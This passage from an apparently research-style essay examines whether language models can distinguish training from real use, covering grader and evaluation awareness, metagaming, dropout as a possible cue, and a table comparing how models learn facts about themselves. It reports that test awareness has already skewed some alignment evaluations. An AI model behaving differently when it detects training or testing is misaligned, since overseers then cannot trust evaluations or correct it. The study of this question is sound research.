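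Grader awareness fell only modestly when Anthropic rewrote the user's messages in some training tasks to make them more realistic and added parts of the software that surrounds the model in real use. The company doesn't identify the features that kept it high, but the tasks themselves may still have looked like training tasks.

OpenAI studies a broader category called metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats metagaming in training separately from metagaming in evaluations.

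The cues in Anthropic's analyses of grader and evaluation awareness come from prompts, tasks and the software around the model, and don't include dropout or noise. Heidari and colleagues mention training awareness and cite the LawZero work, but they build their probe from sentences about users and evaluators. Singh and Chaudhary's categories of cue all concern the prompt.

These studies show that a model can distinguish training from use without noise. They didn't vary noise, so they don't rule out that it has an effect. Training without dropout would remove one possible cue but leave the others, which developers have already found to be strong.

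### Descriptions and experience compared

Different kinds of experience teach a model in different ways. Training a model on a habit changes its behavior, and the model may then be able to describe the change. Training on labelled examples, such as activations paired with the right answer, directly teaches the model what to report. Exposure alone, such as to dropout that is on throughout training, doesn't provide a new habit or a label.

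| What the model learned | How it learned it | Training material | How far the knowledge reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional chatbot's habit (Berglund and colleagues) | Description | 300 paraphrases | The model acted on it 17% of the time |
| A false claim about the world (Slocum and colleagues) | Description | 40,000 documents | New tasks such as writing code and budgeting |
| Its own attitude to risk (Betley and colleagues) | Practising the habit | 288 choices | Self-descriptions |
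| Its own likely answers (Binder and colleagues) | Labelled examples | 30,000 examples | New datasets, but few other kinds of self-knowledge |
| The precision of its weights (Izawa and colleagues) | Labelled examples | About 600 training steps | Failed on new quantization methods |
| Its own writing style (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Chat training | Not designed to teach it | Several kinds of text, but weak against other chatbots |

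These quantities aren't a fair comparison of how much data each method needs. An example that offers a choice between two memes is much shorter than a document, and the model could already take risks and describe risk-taking. Berglund's 17% also comes from GPT-3, an old model. Still, a few hundred examples were enough to teach a model something about itself when the training changed its behaviour in a simple direction. Tasks that required it to report something less familiar took far more examples or didn't generalise well.

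Training on descriptions reliably teaches a model facts it can use in many tasks, including facts about things it has never encountered. It less reliably gets the model to apply a fact to itself, and a description of one cue may not help with another. Practice reliably changes behaviour and can enable the model to report the change, but what the model learns about itself stays close to what it practised. Labelled examples can teach a model to connect an internal state with a word, as the experiments on injected vectors showed, but the model may recognise only the kinds of state it saw in training.

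A model trained without dropout would have to apply a fact it learned from text to an internal cue before it could treat dropout as a sign of training. None of the experiments in the table tested that kind of transfer.

No published study appears to have compared matched models taught the same fact about training, some by description and others by experience. Berglund's experiment with rewards for answering in German comes closest, but it tested whether reading helps a model discover a rewarded behaviour, not which method better teaches a model to recognise its situation. Donnelly and colleagues used both methods on the same model, so their result doesn't show what the examples would have taught on their own.
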